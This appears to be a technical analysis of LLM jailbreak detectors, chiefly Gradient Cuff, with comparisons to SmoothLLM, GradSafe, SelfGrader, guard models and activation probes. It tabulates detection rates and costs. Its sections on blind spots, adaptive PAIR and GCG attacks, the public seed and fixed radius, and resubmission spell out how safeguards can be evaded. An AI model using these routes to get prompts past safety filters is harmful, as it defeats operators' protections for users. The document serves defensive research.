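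Erase-Check deletes parts of the prompt and uses the model to check whether the remaining text is harmful. It makes many queries but still refused nearly every benign prompt on LLaMA-2, so a large number of queries doesn't guarantee a usable detector.

JailGuard also works on text alone, so it needs no access to embeddings. According to Wang and colleagues, it makes larger changes to the prompt than SmoothLLM does, such as paraphrasing it or translating it into another language. It then compares the model's answers using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Like gradient probing, it looks for prompts whose answers change too much, but it still has to generate an answer to every variant.

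The fast detectors in the table compare better with Gradient Cuff than SmoothLLM does. The perplexity filter added 0.03 seconds on Vicuna and caught every GCG prompt on both models, so Gradient Cuff's high scores on GCG matter little to an operator who already runs such a filter. Gradient Cuff is more useful against attacks that produce fluent text. On Vicuna, it stopped 49.2% of AutoDAN prompts, while the filter stopped 1.4%.

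Llama Guard 2 fell behind mainly on Base64, where it caught only 4% of the LLaMA-2 prompts and 49% of the Vicuna prompts. Averaged over the other five attacks, it caught 90.4% on LLaMA-2, compared with 89.9% for Gradient Cuff, and 82.9% on Vicuna, compared with 69.2%. An operator could decode Base64 text before passing it to the guard model, which would take almost no compute.

### Exact gradients

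In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) avoid sampling by using backpropagation. They pair each prompt with the one-word answer "Sure" and compute how the model's weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. They found that these gradients point in similar directions for different harmful prompts, but not for harmless ones.

GradSafe uses only two harmful and two harmless prompts for setup. It splits the gradient of LLaMA-2-7B into about 2.5 million slices and keeps the roughly 200,000 that best separate the harmful pair from the harmless pair. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its slices and those of the harmful examples. Unlike Gradient Cuff, GradSafe uses the gradient's direction and differentiates with respect to the weights rather than the prompt's embedding.

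GradSafe takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, which together need about three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone. For a 100-token prompt, that is equivalent to processing about 300 tokens, while Gradient Cuff processes up to about 15,000. *SelfGrader* reports that GradSafe added 3.23 seconds but needed an extra 51 GB of memory.

An exact gradient has no sampling noise, but it can still measure the wrong thing. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the designers of Gradient Cuff, tested GradSafe on three newer models. It detected 88% to 100% of plain harmful requests but often failed on jailbreaks. It detected 0% of prefilling attacks, which supply the agreeable opening of the model's answer, on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.7% on Mistral-7B. It detected 2.0% of AutoDAN attacks on Mistral.

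According to the researchers, these attacks make "Sure" a natural continuation, so the model's weights need little change to produce it and the gradient GradSafe relies on disappears. GradSafe also did poorly in the broader comparisons. On Llama-3, it missed 64% of jailbreak prompts in Wang and colleagues' test and 63% in *SelfGrader*.

### Grades, guard models and activation probes

The SelfGrader detector asks a language model to grade a prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 100. It calculates the average grade from the probability of each possible grade at the first position of the answer, so the model doesn't need to write a number. In a second request, the model grades how harmless the prompt is. The detector combines the two grades into one score and blocks prompts that score above the midpoint.

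This requires two readings of the prompt with instructions and graded examples, and no sampled text. The verdict is the same every time, apart from rounding differences. The next table gives its developers' results on Llama-3-8B, averaged over six attacks:

| Detector | Jailbreak prompts that passed | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| SelfGrader | 2.5% | 0.77 s |
| Gradient Cuff | 7.7% | 39.76 s |
| GuardReasoner, prompt only | 24.1% | 11.90 s |
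| WildGuard, prompt only | 39.0% | 4.77 s |
| GradSafe | 62.9% | 3.23 s |
| Llama Guard, prompt only | 70.1% | 0.71 s |

SelfGrader also blocked only 1.9% of benign prompts on average. The averages include the doubtful ActorAttack results, but leaving those out doesn't change the order of the top three. SelfGrader then lets through 3.0% of jailbreak prompts, Gradient Cuff 9.1% and GuardReasoner 14.4%. SelfGrader depends heavily on its graded examples. When its developers removed those examples, 70% of jailbreak prompts passed.

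WildGuard and GuardReasoner are language models trained to judge safety. Wang and colleagues measured how often attacks produced harmful answers when each detector was in use. Across nine attacks on Llama-3, the average success rate was 13.5% with GuardReasoner, 14.3% with WildGuard and 14.8% with Gradient Cuff. WildGuard also added much less delay than Gradient Cuff, though it needs memory for a second model.

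Activation probes can take even less computation. While a model reads a prompt, each layer produces numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that uses them to recognize harmful requests. The server computes the activations anyway, so the only extra work is running the classifier.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* compares a simple linear probe with a larger one called SALO. SALO looks for short patterns across neighboring tokens and layers in the middle of the model, where the researchers found the strongest signs of a coming refusal. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts, after filtering out those marked as jailbreaks. Each cell gives the share of jailbreaks caught on Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in that order:

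| Detector | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0%, 1.7%, 12.0% | 17.7%, 36.7%, 76.4% | 10.0%, 2.0%, 76.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 57.9%, 42.9%, 66.5% | 94.6%, 55.8%, 80.6% | 82.0%, 1.6%, 72.0% |
| Linear probe | 96.5%, 68.1%, 87.3% | 82.9%, 71.0%, 64.2% | 99.2%, 32.0%, 98.8% |
| SALO | 99.4%, 99.4%, 98.8% | 88.3%, 96.5%, 85.4% | 98.8%, 98.8%, 100% |

The thresholds allowed each detector to block 10% of the safe prompts in XSTest, many of which sound dangerous. Gradient Cuff was not in this comparison.

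The linear probe has fewer than a million parameters, so running it at every token would add less than 0.02% to the arithmetic of reading the prompt with a 7-billion-parameter model. SALO has fewer than 20 million parameters but applies them at about nine positions in the layer stack, so it would add at most about 3%.

SALO is weak against text that the model doesn't recognize as harmful while processing it. Its developers warn that it may miss Base64 prompts, which Gradient Cuff handled well.

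### How gradient probing could become cheaper

Hu and colleagues tested two ways to save queries: stopping after stage one and using fewer directions. They varied the number of directions from one to ten, with ten answers per point, and detection improved as the number of queries increased. Gradient Cuff had a large lead over SmoothLLM only above 20 queries. They did not test several other savings that seem possible.

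The simplest way to reduce the compute for each check is to generate shorter answers, since many refusals come in the first few words. Cutting the limit from 128 tokens to 16 would reduce the generated text to an eighth, but the detector would miss more late refusals.

The detector would save more tokens by not generating answers at all. It could instead use the probability that the model's answer begins with a refusal, much as SelfGrader uses the probabilities of grades. The model would then process the prompt and each perturbed copy once, which takes about 1,100 tokens instead of 15,000 for a 100-token prompt. This would also remove the sampling noise.

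The first token alone is too ambiguous to identify a refusal. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* altered a model's activations to induce refusals, and some answers began with "I'm" but continued with "happy" instead of "sorry". Xie and colleagues found a similar problem when they varied the answer paired with each prompt. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GradSafe scored 0.936 with "Sure", 0.914 with "I'm sorry" and only 0.687 with "I". A detector should therefore add up the probabilities of several complete opening phrases, though it would still miss refusals that come after a polite opening.

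A detector that keeps sampling could use a sequential test, which decides after each answer whether to continue. It can easily block early because the sum of D², which determines the score, can only grow as the detector adds directions. The threshold corresponds to a sum of about 1.8 on LLaMA-2 and 0.17 on Vicuna. If the model never refuses a jailbreak but always refuses its perturbed copies, each direction adds 1, so the detector could block the jailbreak after 30 queries on LLaMA-2 and 20 on Vicuna.

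Passing an ordinary prompt early is harder, because the last few directions could still push the score over the threshold. To be certain of the same verdict, the detector would need about 100 queries on LLaMA-2 and nearly all 110 on Vicuna. It can stop much earlier if the operator accepts a small risk of error.

A check can sample a few answers from every perturbed copy and pass the prompt if none is a refusal. The table shows the cost and the risk, assuming that the model never refuses the original prompt and refuses every copy equally often. The last two columns are for jailbreaks that would typically score at the threshold. The calculated refusal rate for copies of such a prompt is about 40% on LLaMA-2 and 9% on Vicuna.

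| Answers sampled from each copy | Total queries if none is a refusal | Chance of missing the jailbreak, LLaMA-2 | Chance of missing the jailbreak, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.7% | 38% |
| 2 | 30 | 0.004% | 15% |
| 3 | 40 | below 0.001% | 6% |

On LLaMA-2, this rule would cut the queries needed for most ordinary prompts by more than 80% with little loss. The rule is riskier on Vicuna because the threshold is low. If all the refusals came from one copy, sampling three answers per copy would miss the jailbreak about 24% of the time. Sampling from all ten copies matters because a detector that finished three directions before sampling the others could miss refusals that appear in only a few directions.

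An operator could also run a detector that needs less compute on every prompt and use gradient probing only when the result is uncertain. If one prompt in 20 needed the full check, the average number of queries would fall to 5.5 per prompt. But this setup would miss any unsafe prompt that the first detector classified as safe with high confidence. For example, if Llama Guard 2 did this with Base64 prompts, Gradient Cuff would never check them.

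Hu and colleagues combined Gradient Cuff with Self-Reminder, which adds instructions to behave responsibly around the user's prompt and takes almost no extra computation. The combination refused 92.0% of jailbreaks on LLaMA-2, up from 82.0% with Self-Reminder alone. But Gradient Cuff alone refused 96.8%, and it blocked only 7.0% of benign prompts, compared with 12.6% for the combination.

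## Can attackers exploit the smoothing radius?

Gradient Cuff looks for refusals at a single distance from the prompt, about 1.28, which attackers can work out from the default settings in Hu and colleagues' public code. A jailbreak that still works at that distance can pass the detector, whatever the model does at other distances. Hu and colleagues tested attacks adapted to the detector. One halved the refusal rate on Vicuna, but it didn't use the radius. The only attack that used the detector's settings barely changed the results, and according to its published description, it adds noise 50 times stronger than the detector's.

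### What a prompt has to do to get through

Wang and colleagues count an attack on a guarded model as successful only if the guardrail allows the prompt and the model's answer is harmful. With Gradient Cuff, the prompt must pass both stages, and the model must then comply again when it writes the answer for the user.

To evade the detector, a jailbreak therefore has to keep the model answering both at the original point and across the distance that the detector probes. If the model never refuses the original prompt, the calculation in the previous section implies that a typical score reaches the threshold when about 40% of its responses to perturbed copies are refusals on LLaMA-2, or about 9% on Vicuna. The jailbreak therefore has to work in more than 60% of those responses on LLaMA-2 and more than 91% on Vicuna, even though Vicuna has weaker safety training.

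The jailbreak doesn't have to work at any other distance, because nearly all the probes travel almost equally far.

### Three blind spots

A prompt may be flat at the probed distance even though refusals return at other distances. This could happen without any effort by an attacker. Lin and colleagues scanned noise strengths and found that those that triggered refusals alternated with those that had no effect, so a fixed radius can miss the refusals. Only this one of the three blind spots depends on the choice of radius.

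The slopes for different tokens can also cancel out, because the detector shifts every token by the same vector. Probing at another distance won't reliably fix this, but shifting each token by its own vector would.

The last blind spot is a request that the model never refuses, perhaps because it doesn't recognize the harm. If the model doesn't refuse any nearby version of the prompt either, every D is zero at any radius and in any direction. The LLM-Fuzzer prompts that all passed on Vicuna-13B may be examples. An attacker who finds such a request doesn't need to know anything about the detector. To catch it, the operator needs a different kind of check, such as a check on the answer itself.

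### Does the detector make jailbreaks harder to find?

Hu and colleagues argue that the detector's noisy copies make an adaptive attack "much harder to converge". An ordinary GCG attack needs a string of characters that makes one prompt succeed. To get past the detector, the same string must also work on the noisy copies, which with ten directions means 11 inputs at once.

The argument is plausible for GCG, whose jailbreaks seem to stop working when the embeddings move slightly. It is weaker for attacks that rewrite the whole request in fluent language, because the rewritten prompt may keep its meaning and effect when the embeddings move. The argument is also about how hard noise-resistant jailbreaks are to find, and doesn't show that they are rare.

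Hu and colleagues tested it by adapting three attacks. In the adaptive versions of PAIR and TAP, the attacking model receives the standard refusal whenever Gradient Cuff blocks a prompt, so it can revise its next attempt. These two need only the system's replies. Adaptive GCG needs the model's weights and details of the detector, such as the number of directions. The table gives the share of prompts refused:

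| Attack | LLaMA-2, original | LLaMA-2, adaptive | Vicuna, original | Vicuna, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77.0% | 77.8% | 69.4% | 35.6% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| GCG | 98.8% | 98.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% |

The 34-point fall for PAIR on Vicuna is far too large to be chance, since the published margin of error for each figure is just under 5 points. The 35.6% also includes Vicuna's own refusals, so the detector itself blocked less than that.

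Oddly, TAP didn't improve on the same model, though it works much like PAIR and got the same feedback. Only one of the six combinations produced a large drop, so the tests don't show how often an attacker could repeat PAIR's success.

On Vicuna, SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter did worse than Gradient Cuff against adaptive PAIR and TAP. Gradient Cuff's refusal rate for adaptive PAIR was 91.4% higher than SmoothLLM's and 81.6% higher than the perplexity filter's in relative terms, which means SmoothLLM refused about 19% of the prompts and the perplexity filter about 20%. For adaptive TAP, they refused about 37% and 38%, respectively. The perplexity filter worked best of the three against adaptive GCG, because the optimized strings still read as gibberish.

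### What adaptive GCG did to the scores

Adaptive GCG lowered the gradient-norm scores, but not by enough:

| Model and threshold | Attack | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 429 | GCG | 862 | 1,013 | 1,013 |
| LLaMA-2, 429 | Adaptive GCG | 693 | 930 | 1,013 |
| Vicuna, 131 | GCG | 558 | 876 | 1,003 |
| Vicuna, 131 | Adaptive GCG | 375 | 636 | 867 |

The median score on Vicuna fell 27%, from 876 to 636, but it would have had to fall 85% to reach the threshold. If the model never refuses the original prompt and refuses every copy equally often, a score of 876 means that about 86% of its answers to the copies are refusals, and a score of 636 means about 61%. That is still far above the 9% at which a typical score reaches the threshold.

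Hu and colleagues conclude that the attack reduces the gradient norm as intended but can't get it below the threshold. The scores could also be lower because the harder search produced more strings that failed. The model would then refuse both the original prompt and its copies, and the refusal rate would hardly change between them. Those prompts would get low scores without being noise-resistant jailbreaks, and stage one would block them. Knowing how many of the adaptive strings worked on the unprotected model would help tell the two explanations apart.

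### Did the GCG test use the right noise?

The detector multiplies its random vectors by μ = 0.02, but the adaptive GCG algorithm, as printed, adds the same kind of vectors to the embeddings without scaling them. The attack's noisy copies are therefore about 64 away from the prompt, while the detector's are about 1.28 away.

Taken literally, this would ruin the prompt. A vector of length 64 is about 77 times as long as an average text embedding in a related model, which Qi and colleagues measured at 0.83. After the shift, the embeddings of any two words would have a cosine similarity above 0.999, so the model would receive almost the same vector at every position. The search would then optimize unreadable inputs to succeed, which has little to do with getting past the detector.

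A slip in the notation seems more likely. The detector's formula starts from the same unit-variance vectors, so it would be easy to leave out the multiplication when writing up the attack. The paper's printed gradient formula also lacks the 1/P factor that the reported scores require. And the scores on Vicuna fell at all three percentiles, as one would expect if the attack had used the right distance.

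None of this settles the question. The printed algorithm doesn't list μ among its inputs, the accompanying text mentions only "Gaussian noise", and the code's README describes the detector but not the attack. Failed strings could also have lowered the scores, as explained above.

The printed algorithm has another weakness. The noisy copies influence which changes to the string the attack considers, but the attack picks the best candidate by scoring only the unperturbed prompt. This too may be an abbreviation of the actual code. If the code has either weakness, the GCG result is very weak evidence about an attacker who aims at the correct radius. Even if it has neither, the result covers only one search method. PAIR and TAP add no noise, so their results don't depend on the noise scale.

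### How similar detectors for images failed

Five years before Gradient Cuff, *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) tried the same idea on image classifiers. It aimed to detect adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier choose the wrong label. The method added random noise to each image and measured how the classifier's scores for the possible labels changed. Scores for ordinary images were fairly stable, while those for adversarial images tended to move back towards the correct label. For one classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the detector caught 99.1% of adversarial images with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

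Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defense and averaged the attack objective over 100 noisy copies of the image, using the same noise as the detector. Detection fell only to 71–81% on three classifiers. Adaptive GCG uses the same approach with ten noisy copies. It failed, and Hu and colleagues draw a similarly reassuring conclusion from that.

A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reduced detection to 0% in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They noticed that the detector's score rises when the label changes under noise, and also when confidence in the label of the unaltered input is unusually high. The earlier adaptive attack accounted for the noise but still produced images with abnormal confidence. The new attack made both signals look normal, so the detector could no longer identify the adversarial images. The earlier attack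 had failed because of its objective, and averaging over more noise would not have fixed that. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) independently presented a very similar attack.

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) combined two checks. The first, a noise test, rejects an image if adding noise changes the classifier's predictions too much. The second, meant to catch noise-resistant attacks, counts the steps an attack would need to change the image's label and rejects the image if the number is too high. An adversarial image far enough from the boundary between labels to survive noise should therefore fail the second check. But Tramèr and colleagues found images that passed both, reducing classification accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet with no detections. They add that other researchers had already broken an earlier defense related to the noise test alone. Gradient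 Cuff's second stage resembles that noise test, and the detector has no check for suspiciously stable prompts.

Even a theorem guaranteeing that an input's label is stable doesn't prove that the input is legitimate. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues on certified defenses, which guarantee that no change within a set distance can alter a label. The attack altered images by more than that distance, in ways people couldn't see, and the defenses issued certificates for the wrong labels.

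The comparison with images has limits. Someone attacking an image classifier can change each pixel by a tiny amount and follow exact gradients, but someone attacking a language model through text has to choose whole tokens. Gradient Cuff also probes points between tokens that no typed prompt can reach. But a person writing a jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt, whereas the image attackers had to keep their changes very small. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in text that a model reads).

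### Would a hidden or changing radius help?

A fixed, known radius lets an attacker prepare for one distance. The released code makes this easier because its default random seed is also public and the detector seems to reuse the same ten directions for every prompt. If an operator keeps these defaults, the attacker needs consistency at only ten known points rather than everywhere at that distance. Drawing new, secret directions removes this weakness without extra queries.

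Hiding the radius helps less, because sampling noise rules out small values and garbled answers rule out large ones, leaving few to choose from. An attacker also may not need to know the radius. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether someone could evade Roth and colleagues' detector by querying it repeatedly, without knowing what test it uses. The adaptive PAIR result on Vicuna suggests that this sometimes works against Gradient Cuff.

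An operator could instead vary the radius. The query counts below assume ten answers per point:

| Scheme | Queries per prompt | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed radius | 110 | A jailbreak has to work at only one distance |
| One of three radii, chosen at random | 110 | A jailbreak that evades one radius sometimes passes |
| Ten directions shared among several radii | 110 | Fewer directions at each radius |
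| Ten directions at each of three radii | 310 | Nearly three times the cost, and stricter thresholds |

If a detector picks one of three radii at random for each submission, a jailbreak that evades detection at one radius and always fails at the other two will pass a third of the time. But an attacker who submits it five times has an 87% chance of getting it past the detector at least once.

Tramèr and colleagues found that a randomized image classifier mislabeled 5% to 10% of attempts on unaltered images by chance, so an attacker could succeed just by resubmitting an image. Gradient Cuff already has some of this weakness because it samples its answers. An operator could generate the radius, the directions and the sampling draws from a secret key combined with the prompt's text. The same prompt would then get the same verdict nearly every time, but a small edit to the text would produce a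 new random draw.

Every radius also needs its own threshold, because a single one would be too strict at short distances and too lenient at long ones. If the operator checks every prompt at all three radii and allows each check to block 5% of benign prompts, together they could block up to 15%. To be sure of staying at 5% overall, the operator would have to allow each about 1.7%. Stricter targets considerably reduce detection on Vicuna, as the original test with a 1% target showed.

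Using more kinds of noise can make a detector easier to evade, as happened with one image detector. One version of Roth and colleagues' method used ten kinds of noise, with different strengths and distributions, and needed thousands of noisy evaluations per image. It caught only 10% of adversarial images from the first attack that Tramèr and colleagues tried, while the version with one kind of noise caught 17%. The thresholds had to change to keep the false positive rate fixed, and this lost more detections than the extra noise gained.

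Another option is to stop estimating slopes and spread the 100 queries over 100 random distances, one at each. Suppose a jailbroken model refuses again at every distance in 5% of the range and at none outside it. A fixed radius chosen without knowledge of the prompt has a 5% chance of landing in that part. A detector that samples 100 random distances and blocks after three refusals would catch the jailbreak 88% of the time. It would also block about 8% of benign prompts that the model refuses 1% of the time at every distance. These figures are calculated, and nobody appears to have tested such a detector, but Lin and colleagues' success in scanning the whole range of noise strengths gives some reason to try it.

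### Who pays for the search?

The operator runs detection on every prompt, usually with all 110 queries, while an attacker can stop searching once a jailbreak works and reuse it until the operator notices.

On a hosted service, the operator even pays for most of the attacker's search. Someone who tries 20 versions of a prompt sends 20 messages, but the detector may generate up to 2,200 answers to check them. Using 20 directions instead of ten widens this gap, because every check then takes 210 queries, including checks on people who have never tried a jailbreak. The extra directions make the test somewhat more accurate, but the attacker faces it only during the search.

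An attacker with a private copy of an open model has to supply the computation for the checks, but the total is modest. Running the full detector on 1,000 candidate prompts takes up to 110,000 model answers, the same as the operator needs to check 1,000 ordinary prompts. A busy service might receive 1,000 prompts in a few minutes.

Searching on a hosted service leaves a trail of blocked prompts that the operator can use. At the 3.4% false positive rate measured on Vicuna, an ordinary user who sends 20 prompts has a 50% chance of at least one block, so a single block is weak evidence of an attack. But if the blocks are independent, only about one ordinary user in 2,200 would get five or more. Suspending accounts after five blocks in 20 prompts would interrupt many searches without any extra queries. It would also suspend some innocent people who often ask about sensitive subjects, and an attacker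 could spread the search over several accounts.
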